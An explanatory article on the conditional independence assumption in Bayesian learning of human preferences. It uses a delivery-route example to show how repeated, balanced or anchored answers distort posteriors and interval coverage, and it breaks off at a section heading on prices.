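# Conditional independence assumptions in learning human preferences

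## What the assumption says and why it is made

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what a person wants from what they say and do. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a machine's goal by hand, often because the people the machine serves want different things. The evidence can be a choice between two options, a rating, a demonstration of the task, or a correction made while the machine is working. Here, "answer" means any of these.

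A program that learns preferences has to combine many answers into one estimate. Most programs treat each answer as separate evidence that depends only on the person's preferences and the current question, not on anything that happened earlier. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It makes the arithmetic very easy, but it is also a claim about people, who remember their earlier answers, get tired, and come to see a task differently as they work on it.

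For example, a delivery robot can reach a customer's street by a quiet route or a fast one, and a program repeatedly asks the customer which one the robot should take. A customer who cares more about quiet says "quiet" with probability 0.7 and "fast" otherwise. A customer who cares more about speed says "quiet" with probability 0.3. The program does not know which kind of customer it has, so it starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely.

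### Reward weights, prior and posterior

To learn from such answers, a program needs a description of what the person cares about, commonly a weighted sum. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, multiply each feature of a robot's path by a reward weight, which expresses how much the person cares about that feature, and add up the results. The weights are written θ, and the sum is the reward of the path. For a delivery route, the features might be the minutes it takes and the number of bedroom windows it passes. The program can measure both, so it only has to learn the weights. The route example allows only two possible values of θ, "quiet matters more" and "speed matters more".

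Before any answer arrives, the program holds a prior, a probability for each possible θ. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed answers if the reward weights were θ. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over θ after the program has taken the answers into account:

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(answers | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must still be divided by a constant to make the probabilities add up to one. This constant is the same for every θ. Any other factor that does not contain θ cancels in the division and so drops out of the posterior.

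Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from what it does. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) keep a whole distribution over reward functions, not just the best guess, because behaviour seldom contains enough information to identify one reward function. In their example, an agent keeps taking an action that may land it in any of three places, and a high reward at any one of them would explain the behaviour. A single estimate would hide this ambiguity, which anyone acting on the estimate needs to know about.

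### Noisily rational choice

The likelihood needs a model of how a person with weights θ answers a question. People do not always pick the option that suits them better, so the model has to leave room for lapses. In noisily rational choice, the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B),

P(A | θ) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

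The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so people choose more reliably when the difference is large and less reliably when it is small. If a customer says "quiet" with probability 0.7, then β times the reward difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85.

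Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option formula, now named after them, in 1952. It remains the standard model of a pairwise question, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the same exponential form to demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice between stopping the robot where it stands and letting it finish what it was doing. They also give a reason for the exponential form. If one knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the distribution that assumes the least beyond this (the one with maximum entropy) is the noisily rational one. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

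Other noise models would also work for the route example. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) treats each answer as the person's true preference passed through a noisy channel, which sometimes replaces it with another option at fixed odds. For instance, a customer whose true answer is "quiet" might say "fast" three times in ten. The conditional independence assumption concerns how the answers relate to one another, so it does not depend on which of these models one picks.

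### From the chain rule to a product

Write qₜ for question number t, aₜ for the answer to it, and hₜ for the history, meaning all the questions and answers before question t. For a list of questions fixed in advance, and a person who cannot react to a question before hearing it, the chain rule of probability gives the likelihood of the whole series:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | θ, q₁, …, qₙ) = P(a₁ | θ, q₁) × P(a₂ | θ, q₂, h₂) × … × P(aₙ | θ, qₙ, hₙ)

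This is exact whatever people are like, but it is nearly useless as it stands. If each question has two possible answers, 512 different series of answers can come before the tenth question, and the program would need a probability for the tenth answer after every one of them, for every θ.

Conditional independence removes the histories. Once one knows θ and the present question, earlier answers tell nothing more about the present answer, so P(aₜ | θ, qₜ, hₜ) equals P(aₜ | θ, qₜ), and the likelihood becomes a plain product:

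P(a₁, …, aₙ | θ, q₁, …, qₙ) = P(a₁ | θ, q₁) × P(a₂ | θ, q₂) × … × P(aₙ | θ, qₙ)

Under this assumption, a model of a single answer is enough to model a series of answers of any length. The assumption also lets a program combine different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and they explicitly state that the formula holds if each observation is conditionally independent given the reward.

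The practical gain is that each answer updates the posterior once. As Bıyık and colleagues write it, the new posterior is proportional to the old posterior times the likelihood of the latest answer, and after that the program can discard the answer. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes the same cycle for observations in general, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next. In the route example a "quiet" answer is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable from a customer who cares more about quiet, so each one multiplies the odds by 7/3:

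| "Quiet" answers in a row | Odds that quiet matters more | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | (7/3)⁴ = 29.6 to 1 | 0.97 |

The order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior either, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Three "quiet" answers and one "fast" leave the odds at 5.4 to 1 whether the "fast" came on the first day or the last. This is convenient but discards information. A customer who says "fast" once and "quiet" from then on may have tried the fast route and regretted it, and a customer who switches to "fast" at the end may have changed their mind. The product gives both the same posterior as a customer who said "fast" once by mistake in the middle.

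### The justification from a stationary demonstrator

The best-known argument for the product comes from Ramachandran and Amir, who watch an expert acting in a series of situations and make two assumptions. The first is that the expert tries to maximise total reward, and so does not, for example, make random moves to explore the surroundings. The second is that the expert follows a stationary policy, which is a way of acting that does not change over time or depend on earlier actions and observations.

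Stationarity justifies the product, while the maximising assumption determines the form of each factor, making the probability of an action rise exponentially with the reward the expert can expect after taking it. One could therefore replace the maximising assumption with a realistic model of human error and still have a product. An expert who maximises reward perfectly but is still learning how the robot handles would violate stationarity but not the maximising assumption.

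Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which would satisfy the assumption. Such an agent has finished learning before anyone observes it, but real demonstrators often learn while they demonstrate.

Later work tends to state the assumption in terms of what the person is thinking. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık and colleagues assume that people do not consider their previous demonstrations when they give a new one, and that an answer to a question depends only on that question and the reward weights. They give no separate argument for this. The assumption has since become part of software tools such as *APReL* (2021), a library for learning rewards from preferences, which starts from demonstrations that it treats as conditionally independent. But demonstrations can be dependent even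 if people do not consider the earlier ones. A tired person may give a run of sloppy demonstrations without thinking about the previous ones, and the sloppiness of one then predicts the sloppiness of the next.

### Correlated answers, unequal noise and real dependence

Despite the word "independence", conditionally independent answers are correlated when the program doesn't know θ. At the start, the program gives a "quiet" answer a probability of 0.5. After one "quiet" answer, it gives another "quiet" a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The program can learn only because of this correlation, which arises because the first answer is evidence about θ and θ affects the second. If the program already knew that this customer cares more about quiet, the probability of "quiet" would be 0.7 both before and after the first answer.

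Educational testing uses the same assumption, called local independence, with a pupil's ability in place of θ. *A diagnostic procedure to detect departures from local independence* (Edwards, Houts and Cai, 2017) explains that under this assumption only the modelled trait makes the answers vary together. Answers to different questions are correlated across a class because better pupils get more of them right, but they should be uncorrelated among pupils of equal ability.

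Conditional independence also does not require every answer to be equally reliable. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) assumes that demonstrations are independent given the weights and also identically distributed, but the second assumption can be dropped without losing the product. Jeon and colleagues allow each answer its own β, and *Asking Smarter Questions* sets a β for each question. Suppose all customers get careless at the same known point, so that the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 from the third question on. Four "quiet" answers then give odds of (7/3)² × (3/2)² = 12.25 to 1, a posterior of 0.92. The evidence is weaker than before, but the likelihood is still a product, now with unequal factors.

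Unequal noise limits the claim that order is irrelevant. The program can still process the answers in any sequence, provided each keeps its own factor, but it matters which answer the customer gave at which point. With these numbers, a single "fast" among three "quiet" answers leaves a posterior of 0.69 if it came first, when the customer was attentive, and 0.84 if it came last.

Answers remain dependent even when θ is known if something the program cannot see affects several of them. Suppose half of all customers are alert throughout and half are tired throughout. An alert customer gives the answer that matches their preference with probability 0.9, and a tired one with probability 0.5. Averaged over the two groups, a customer who cares more about quiet says "quiet" with probability 0.7, as in the original example, so the model of a single answer is right, but multiplying these probabilities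 gives the wrong result for a series of answers. If a customer is known to care more about quiet, a first "quiet" makes it more likely that they are alert, which raises the probability of a second "quiet" from 0.70 to 0.76. After three in a row, the probability of a fourth is 0.84. A program that multiplies as before will be overconfident, and with other kinds of dependence its estimate can also end up wrong.

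The last two examples both involve tiredness, but they differ in whether the program can account for it. If everyone tires on the same schedule, the question number stands in for tiredness and the likelihood is still a product over the answers. This is also true if tiredness differs between people, provided the program can measure it and include it in the likelihood. If it differs between people and is not observed, it becomes a hidden state that makes the answers dependent. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* describes the parallel in testing, where answers that still correlate after one removes the contribution of the modelled trait either depend on each other or reflect a second trait that the model omits.

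The hidden state can be more concrete than mood, such as which person is answering. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) learn from several people with different preferences without knowing who gave which ranking. They assume that each ranking comes from one of these people at random, with fixed probabilities, and multiply the likelihoods of the rankings together. This is correct if the respondent is drawn independently for each ranking. But if one person answers ten questions in a row, each ranking is evidence about who is answering and so helps predict the others, even when every person's weights are known.

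### Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers

Many programs use active querying instead of a fixed list of questions. Given the answers so far, the program picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. The fifth question then depends on the first four answers, but this dependence alone does not invalidate the product.

Specialists in testing met the puzzle in adaptive tests, where a pupil who does well gets harder questions. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, note that the usual definition of local independence appears to give wrong probabilities for such tests. Their solution is to write the selection of questions into the formula. In the notation used above, the probability of everything that happened, questions included, is

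P(q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ | θ) = ∏ₜ P(qₜ | hₜ, θ) × P(aₜ | θ, qₜ, hₜ)

where ∏ₜ means "multiply over all t". The first factor describes how the program picks its question. The program sees only the history and has no private access to θ, so this factor is P(qₜ | hₜ), the same number for every θ. It therefore cancels when one normalises the posterior, however elaborate the rule for choosing questions may be. What remains are the answer factors, and if those satisfy conditional independence they form the familiar product. Myers and colleagues take both steps in one line of their derivation, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) repeats it before turning to rewards that change over time.

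The cancellation removes the question factors only. If people's answers do depend on what they said before, the history stays in the answer factors, and active querying does nothing to take it out. (It can also make matters worse, because a program that misreads the answers will choose its next questions badly.)

*Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes a small adaptive test with three questions. Everyone starts with question A. Those who get it wrong go on to an easy question B, and those who get it right go on to a hard question C. Every record that contains an answer to C therefore contains a correct answer to A, whatever the pupil's ability. Counts of how often pairs of answers occur together will show a dependence between A and C that comes only from the routing rule. The posterior for a pupil's ability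 is unaffected, because the rule uses nothing about the pupil beyond the answer to A, which is already in the likelihood. However, checks that rely on counting pairs need a correction for the routing.

The same reasoning fills a small gap in the argument from stationarity. The situations in which Ramachandran and Amir's expert acts are not independent, because each action helps determine the next situation. But the probability of reaching a particular situation after a given action does not depend on the reward, so those factors cancel just as the question factors do. A stopping rule also cancels if it depends only on the answers so far. Bıyık and colleagues use one that ends the session once the burden of answering the best remaining question outweighs the information the program expects to gain from it.

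The cancellation fails when whoever picks the question knows something about θ that is missing from the record. An experimenter who has talked to the customer beforehand might choose questions with that conversation in mind. More often, the person who answers also decides which question to answer. Jeon and colleagues study this for a robot that accepts several kinds of feedback. Somebody who switches the robot off has also chosen not to correct or instruct it, and that choice depends on what they want. P(qₜ | hₜ, θ) then varies with θ, and a program that leaves it out loses evidence about θ that it could have used by modeling how the person chooses feedback.

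## What dependence does to the posterior

Suppose the customer in the route example does not think every question through. With probability 0.5 they repeat their last answer, and otherwise they answer afresh, saying "quiet" with the usual probability of 0.7 or 0.3. Over a long series, 70% or 30% of the answers are still "quiet", so the model of a single answer is again correct. The only error is multiplying the probabilities of the answers as if they were independent.

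### What a repeated answer is worth

After one "quiet", a customer who cares more about quiet says "quiet" again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and a customer who cares more about speed does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The second "quiet" should therefore multiply the odds by 0.85/0.65 = 1.31, but a program that assumes conditional independence multiplies them by 7/3. In log odds, where the contributions of the answers add up, the program adds 0.85 for the repeated answer instead of 0.27, about three times as much as it should.

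A changed answer keeps its full weight. A customer switches from "quiet" to "fast" only when answering afresh, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for one kind of customer and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the other. The ratio is 3/7, exactly as it would be without repetition. The 0.5 cancels because both kinds of customer answer afresh equally often. (If people who care about quiet were also more prone to repeat themselves, the repetition would itself be evidence about θ.)

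Four "quiet" answers in a row now give odds of 7/3 × 1.31³ = 5.2 to 1, a posterior of 0.84. Under conditional independence, the same answers gave 29.6 to 1 and 0.97. Out of 100 customers who say "quiet" four times in a row, 16 care more about speed, but a program that assumes conditional independence predicts about 3. If that program stops asking once its posterior reaches 95%, it stops after the fourth answer, although it takes nine "quiet" answers in a row to justify that figure.

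The damage depends on how often people repeat themselves:

| Probability of repeating the last answer | Log odds from a repeated "quiet" | Posterior after four "quiet" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the customer answers only one question, and the other three answers are copies. All these figures depend on knowing the repetition probability, which in practice someone has to estimate.

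### When order starts to matter

Under conditional independence, seven "quiet" answers and three "fast" ones give a posterior of 0.97 in any order. If the customer instead repeats the previous answer half the time, as before, seven "quiet" answers followed by three "fast" ones give a posterior of 0.75. After the first answer, this series contains six repeated "quiet" answers, one change and two repeated "fast" answers. The change cancels the first answer, and the two repeated "fast" answers cancel two of the repeated "quiet" ones. The four remaining repeated "quiet" answers give odds of 2.9 to 1.

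The series QFQQFQQFQQ also has seven "quiet" answers and three "fast" ones, but its posterior is 0.84. It contains three repeated "quiet" answers and no repeated "fast" ones. The three switches to "fast" cancel the three switches back, which leaves the first answer and the three repeats. Together these give the same evidence as a series of only four "quiet" answers.

Changes always cancel in this way, since a switch to "fast" must come between two switches to "quiet". The posterior therefore depends only on the first answer, the last answer, and how many more repeats there are of one kind than of the other. A series and its mirror image carry the same evidence, so FFFQQQQQQQ also gives 0.75. The latest answers would count for more if the customer's preference were drifting, but here the preference is fixed and the customer is only answering lazily. Correcting for order requires knowing what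 kind of dependence produced the series.

The same issue arises in psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a stimulus affects what people perceive and report, where each stimulus is often chosen based on earlier responses. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* states the usual position that well-trained observers behave the same way throughout an experiment, so the order of data collection cannot bias the inference. The paper leaves open whether observers do behave this way, and notes that they might adapt to the particular stimuli the program shows them.

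### The effective number of answers

The effective number of answers is how many independent answers would carry as much information as the dependent ones collected. One can work it out from the variance of an average. Count each "quiet" as 1 and each "fast" as 0, and let v be the variance of a single answer for a customer with known θ. If the answers are independent, the average of n of them has variance v/n. If answers k places apart have correlation rᵏ, each such pair adds a covariance of v × rᵏ to the variance of the sum, and there are n − k such pairs, each counted twice:

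Variance of the sum = v × [n + 2 × Σₖ (n − k) rᵏ]

For a long series the bracket is close to n(1 + r)/(1 − r). The average of n dependent answers then varies as much as the average of

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. In the repetition model r is simply the probability of repeating: after a "quiet" the chance of another is 0.85, after a "fast" it is 0.35, and the difference is 0.5. With r = 0.5 the formula gives n/3. Three hundred answers are worth a hundred.

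The formula applies to a program that averages the answers. A program with the correct repetition model does slightly better because it can weight changes and repeats differently. For a customer who says "quiet" 70% of the time, it gets about 0.36 of an independent answer's worth of information from each answer.

A program that treats the n answers as independent reports an interval that is too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A 95% interval should extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, but this one extends only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 true standard errors. Its coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the true value, is therefore about 74% instead of 95%.

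Correlation that fades with distance is the milder case. If every pair of answers has the same correlation ρ, however far apart they are, there are n(n − 1) covariances of equal size and the effective number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Such a correlation arises when a hidden state lasts through the whole session. In the earlier example, customers' answers match their preference with probability 0.9 when they are alert and 0.5 when they are tired. For customers who care more about quiet, the correlation between any two answers from the same customer is 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, so the limit is 5.25. A hundred answers from one such customer give as much information about the average rate of 0.7 as five independent answers would. If 25 customers with the same preference answer four questions each, the hundred answers are equivalent to about 64 independent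 ones.

The next table compares the two kinds of correlation. The coverage figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for ten answers.

| Answers | Effective number, r = 0.5 and fading | Coverage of a 95% interval | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 for all pairs | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 78% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 100 | 34 | 75% | 9.2 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 334 | 74% | 9.9 | 15% |

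With ten answers, a correlation of 0.1 shared by all the answers seems harmless compared with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. With a thousand, it makes the interval far too narrow, because the interval keeps shrinking after the estimate has stopped improving. A weak correlation that persists even between distant answers is also harder to notice, because neighbouring answers look almost independent.

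*Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) derives the same formula for psychophysical experiments. In its model, an observer's probability of a correct response varies between blocks of trials, by an amount set by a parameter η between 0 and 1. The share of correct responses in a block of N trials then has 1 + (N − 1)η² times the variance it would have if the trials were independent, so η² corresponds to ρ. At η = 0.2, a block of any length gives at most as much information as 25 independent trials.

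They also estimated η on real data from experienced observers who had to detect or compare faint patterns. Of the 489 data sets that both their new program and an older one could fit, 293 had passed the older program's test of fit, and η was practically zero for these. A few estimates reached about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.35. So independence was a fair approximation for much of this data. But these were trained people doing a simple perceptual task, so it is hard to say how far the result carries over to someone comparing delivery routes.

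### Simulated observers whose behaviour changes

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from simulations, where the true value is known. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, studied the psychometric function, the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a response. It is similar to the noisily rational choice model, with stimulus strength in place of the difference in reward. The usual analysis assumes that each response depends only on the current stimulus. Fründ and colleagues simulated observers who violate this assumption, then analysed their responses as if it held.

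Schütt and colleagues describe two kinds of simulated observer, one that learned during the experiment and one whose performance fluctuated. For both, the confidence intervals were too narrow, and so were the Bayesian credible intervals, which a preference learner would report. Fründ and colleagues found that collecting more trials did not fix the problem, as the table above would suggest, since coverage there falls or levels off as answers accumulate.

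They also propose widening the intervals by a factor based on how far the responses scatter around the fitted curve. In their simulations, this corrected the intervals almost regardless of the number of trials and the kind of violation, which makes it useful when the cause of the dependence is unknown. However, the factor changes only the width of the interval, so if dependence has shifted the estimate, the interval will still be centred on the wrong value.

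Schütt and colleagues later simulated dependence between trials in more detail, with 360,000 data sets of 50 to 800 trials each. One simulated observer had a threshold (the stimulus strength at the midpoint of the curve) that wandered slowly, keeping 95% of its distance from the average from one trial to the next. Another found the task easier after a correct response and harder after a wrong one. For these observers, the analysis that assumes independence gave worse intervals as the number of trials grew. A model that lets performance vary between blocks did better, but the coverage of its 95% intervals for the threshold still ranged from 75% to 98%, and was lowest for the observer with the wandering threshold.

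Another observer in the same study had to say which of two intervals contained a target, and leaned towards whichever interval had been correct on the previous trial. This helped as often as it hurt, so the number of correct responses varied no more than it would for independent trials, and the uncertainty intervals needed no widening. But the fitted curve was 18% to 42% wider than the one that generated the responses, so the observer seemed less sensitive to the stimulus than they were. A preference learner would make the corresponding mistake about β and treat a person with a habit as one who hardly cares which option they get.

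### A displaced estimate

Repetition does not change the long-run share of "quiet" answers, so a program that ignores repetition is overconfident, but its estimate still converges to the right value given enough answers. Other kinds of dependence do change that share.

Suppose the program now estimates the log odds of "quiet", which can be any number, instead of choosing between two kinds of customer. The customer's true log odds are 0.4, so they would say "quiet" 60% of the time if earlier answers had no influence. But their first answer was a hasty "fast", which lowers the log odds of "quiet" in every later answer by 0.6. This is a simple case of anchoring, in which an earlier number, option or answer pulls a later judgment toward it. The later answers have log odds of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the customer says "quiet" 45% of the time.

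If a program doesn't model the anchor, its estimate settles near −0.2. After 400 later answers, the standard error is 1/√(400 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.10. With a flat prior and the expected share of "quiet" answers, the posterior is close to a normal distribution around −0.2 with that spread, and its 95% interval runs from −0.40 to just below zero. The correct sign is positive, meaning that this customer prefers the quiet route. As data accumulates, the program becomes more certain of the wrong sign, and the probability it assigns to the correct one falls from 31% after 25 answers to 16% after 100 and about 2% after 400.

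If the same customer had happened to say "quiet" first, and that had raised the later log odds by 0.6, the program would have settled near 1.0, even though the customer's preferences were the same in both cases.

The 400 answers alone would not reveal the anchor. Once the first answer has set it, the later ones are independent of one another and look exactly like those of an unanchored customer whose log odds are −0.2, so a check for correlation between neighbouring answers would find none. Detecting the anchor requires varying it, for example by comparing customers who started from different first questions.

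Pooling many people's answers cancels the errors only if their anchors point in different directions. If everyone has the same anchor, pooling removes none of the error. If half the customers have an anchor of +0.6 and half have −0.6, their pooled answers settle at 0.37, close to the true 0.4. The estimate is slightly low because the curve from log odds to probability flattens towards its ends. With anchors of +2 and −2, the pooled estimate drops to 0.17, which has the right sign but makes the customers seem to care much less than they do.

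Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about the people whose choices between two outputs train language models. They suppose that a rater's judgments depend on a state such as strain from distressing material. If the effects of that state are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference, they act as extra noise that a large data set averages away. If the state pushes many raters in the same direction for a long time, averaging does not remove its influence, even when the raters are independent of one another. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which lowers the effective number of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They have not yet measured how large such shifts are, so their argument shows that preference data could be affected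 this way but not how often it is.

A displaced estimate can also cause larger errors on new questions than on the ones the program asked. Suppose the quiet route takes five minutes longer, and the program already has the correct weight for how much the customer minds passing bedroom windows. Its model has no term for an anchor, so it can account for the missing 0.6 only by raising its estimate of the customer's dislike of delay by 0.12 per minute. This reproduces the customer's answers to the original question perfectly, but for a quiet route that takes twenty minutes longer, the error in the log odds is 2.4.

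### The closest wrong model

A model is misspecified when no value of θ can reproduce the process that generated the answers. The program's model is misspecified for the anchored customer because it cannot represent a first answer that shifts the later ones. Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior, and statisticians have worked out in general where it concentrates as answers accumulate.

Compare two candidate values of θ. Each new answer changes the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that answer. Over many answers the average change in log odds approaches its expected value under the process that really produces the answers. Whichever candidate predicts better on average gains ground at a steady rate, and its lead in the odds grows exponentially. The usual measure of how badly a candidate predicts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

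D(θ) = Σₐ P₀(a) × ln[P₀(a)/P(a | θ)]

where P₀(a) is the true probability of answer a. It is zero if the candidate gives every answer its true probability and positive otherwise. After n answers, the odds of one candidate against another are roughly exp(n × the difference in D).

For the 400 later answers, P₀ is 0.45 for "quiet" and 0.55 for "fast". Log odds of −0.2 match these probabilities, so the divergence there is zero. The customer's true log odds of 0.4 predict "quiet" 60% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.045. Over 400 answers this adds up to about 18, so the posterior density at the true value is about 60 million times lower than at −0.2. "Closest" refers only to how well a candidate predicts the answers, not to how near it is to what the person cares about.

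The result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates on a single point, and shows that exponential models behave well in this respect. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest divergence.

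Restricting θ to the support of the prior matters even in the route example, where θ has two possible values. Take a customer who cares more about quiet, whose log odds are 0.85. An anchor of −0.6 lowers their rate of "quiet" answers to 0.56. That is closer to 0.7 than to 0.3, so the program still ends up identifying the customer correctly. An anchor of −1 lowers the rate to 0.46, and the program becomes certain that the customer is the other kind. With a short list of candidates, an error can therefore leave the final conclusion unchanged until it is large enough to reverse it.

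Berk's carrier may contain more than one point, and he gives an example in which the posterior never converges. This can happen with the tired customers. A customer who is too tired to care says "quiet" with probability 0.5, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7. The correct posterior stays near 0.5 however many questions one asks, because the answers contain no information about the preference. In a program that doesn't model tiredness, each "quiet" adds 0.85 to the log odds and each "fast" subtracts 0.85, so the log odds follow a random walk. After a hundred such answers, there is a 62% chance that the program assigns more than 99% probability to one kind of customer. It is wrong in half of those cases, because the answers were random.

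Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the theory of how wide the posterior is. When the model is correct and well-behaved and there is plenty of data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose spread matches the real uncertainty of the estimate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that a wrong model also gives a nearly normal posterior, centered near the parameter value that minimizes the divergence from the true distribution. But the spread of that posterior may not match the real uncertainty. The spread depends on how sharply the divergence rises around its minimum, while the real uncertainty also depends on how much the data vary, which a wrong model can misjudge.

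The paper's example is a model that assumes measurements have variance 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior centres on the right mean, but its interval is too narrow by a factor of σ. The repetition model's interval for the share of "quiet" answers is too narrow for the same reason. The variance of the average is three times what the program assumes, so σ² is in effect 3 and coverage is 74%. Coverage approaches zero as σ² grows. Most of the paper deals with independent observations from the wrong distribution, but its main theorem, which describes the shape of the posterior, does not require independence. It requires that the likelihood have a suitable shape near the parameter value closest to the truth, and that the posterior concentrate around that value fast enough.

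These results describe what happens with a great deal of data. After a session of twenty questions, the prior and chance still strongly affect the posterior. For the anchored customer, though, 400 answers were enough to make the displacement decisive.

### Posteriors that are too wide

In the example of Kleijn and van der Vaart, the interval is too wide if the true variance is below 1. Ignoring dependence also makes the interval too wide when people balance their answers. A customer who has just had the quiet route may feel that it is time for the fast one, or may want to seem even-handed. Suppose a customer who cares more about quiet says "quiet" with probability 0.6 after a "quiet" and 0.93 after a "fast". Over a long series, 70% of the answers are still "quiet", but they are spread more evenly than independent answers would be, and neighbouring answers have a correlation of −1/3. The formula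 n(1 − r)/(1 + r) then gives 2n, so each answer counts as two independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval has over 99% coverage.

A customer who cares more about speed and balances to the same degree gives a second "quiet" in a row with probability 0.067. A repeated "quiet" therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.067 = 9, which adds 2.2 to the log odds. This is more than two and a half times what the program adds, because the customer has repeated an answer despite an inclination to switch. Two "quiet" answers in a row justify a posterior above 0.95, but a program that assumes independence would need four.

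This error is usually the less harmful one, since it leads to extra questions but seldom to a wrong decision. It can still matter if the extra questions tire the person, or if someone discards an estimate that was good enough to use.

A person can also both repeat and balance, sticking with an answer for a question or two and then feeling that a change is due. For a long series of n answers, the effective number is n divided by one plus twice the sum of the correlations at all distances. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring answers, −0.2 between answers two apart, and zero beyond that, the divisor is 1.2 and each answer is worth 0.83 of an independent one. Someone who measured only the correlation between neighbours, and assumed that it fades geometrically with distance, would put the figure at 0.54.

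## Anchoring and the influence of earlier answers

People who repeat or balance their answers are reacting to their previous answer. They may also react to the previous item, to what their earlier answers imply, or to a number in the first question. These influences produce different patterns in the data, and some produce almost no pattern.

### How an earlier answer enters a later one

Suppose a person rates items on a numerical scale. Write rₜ for the rating that item t would get from the person's reward weights alone, yₜ for the rating they give, m for their average rating, and eₜ for noise that is independent from one item to the next. If the last rating pulls the next one towards it, then

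yₜ = rₜ + λ(yₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

with λ between 0 and 1. Ratings come out too high after a high rating and too low after a low one, and the influence of any single rating shrinks by a factor of λ at each step. Psychologists call this assimilation.

A contrast effect has the opposite sign. An item looks worse after a good one and better after a bad one:

yₜ = rₜ − κ(rₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

Contrast is easier to handle because this formula contains the previous item, not the previous rating. Since the previous item is known, the program can treat the two items together as the present question, and the likelihood is again a product of one term per rating. This fails if the person misjudged the previous item, because they then contrast the present item with their impression of the previous one, and their earlier rating is evidence about that impression.

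A wish to appear consistent works through what earlier answers imply. For a yes-or-no question, let sₜ be 1 if the earlier answers imply "yes", −1 if they imply "no", and 0 if they imply nothing. Then

log odds of "yes" = β × (reward of "yes" − reward of "no") + c × sₜ

where c measures how much the person minds contradicting themselves. This leaves too few contradictions in the data. Take a customer who has no preference at all among three routes and answers the three pairwise questions at random. Two of the eight possible sets of answers go round in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so this customer contradicts themselves 25% of the time. A customer who is just as indifferent but remembers their answers and avoids contradictions never does, and appears to have a firm ranking.

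Finally, the first question can set a reference level for everything that follows. If b is a number mentioned in that question,

yₜ = rₜ + α(b − m₀) + eₜ

where m₀ is the number that would leave the ratings unchanged, and α sets the strength of the anchor. Every later rating shifts by the same amount, so the differences between ratings are correct and, as with the anchored customer, only a comparison of different starting points reveals the shift. For prices, a common multiplier often describes the data better than a common shift.

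### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

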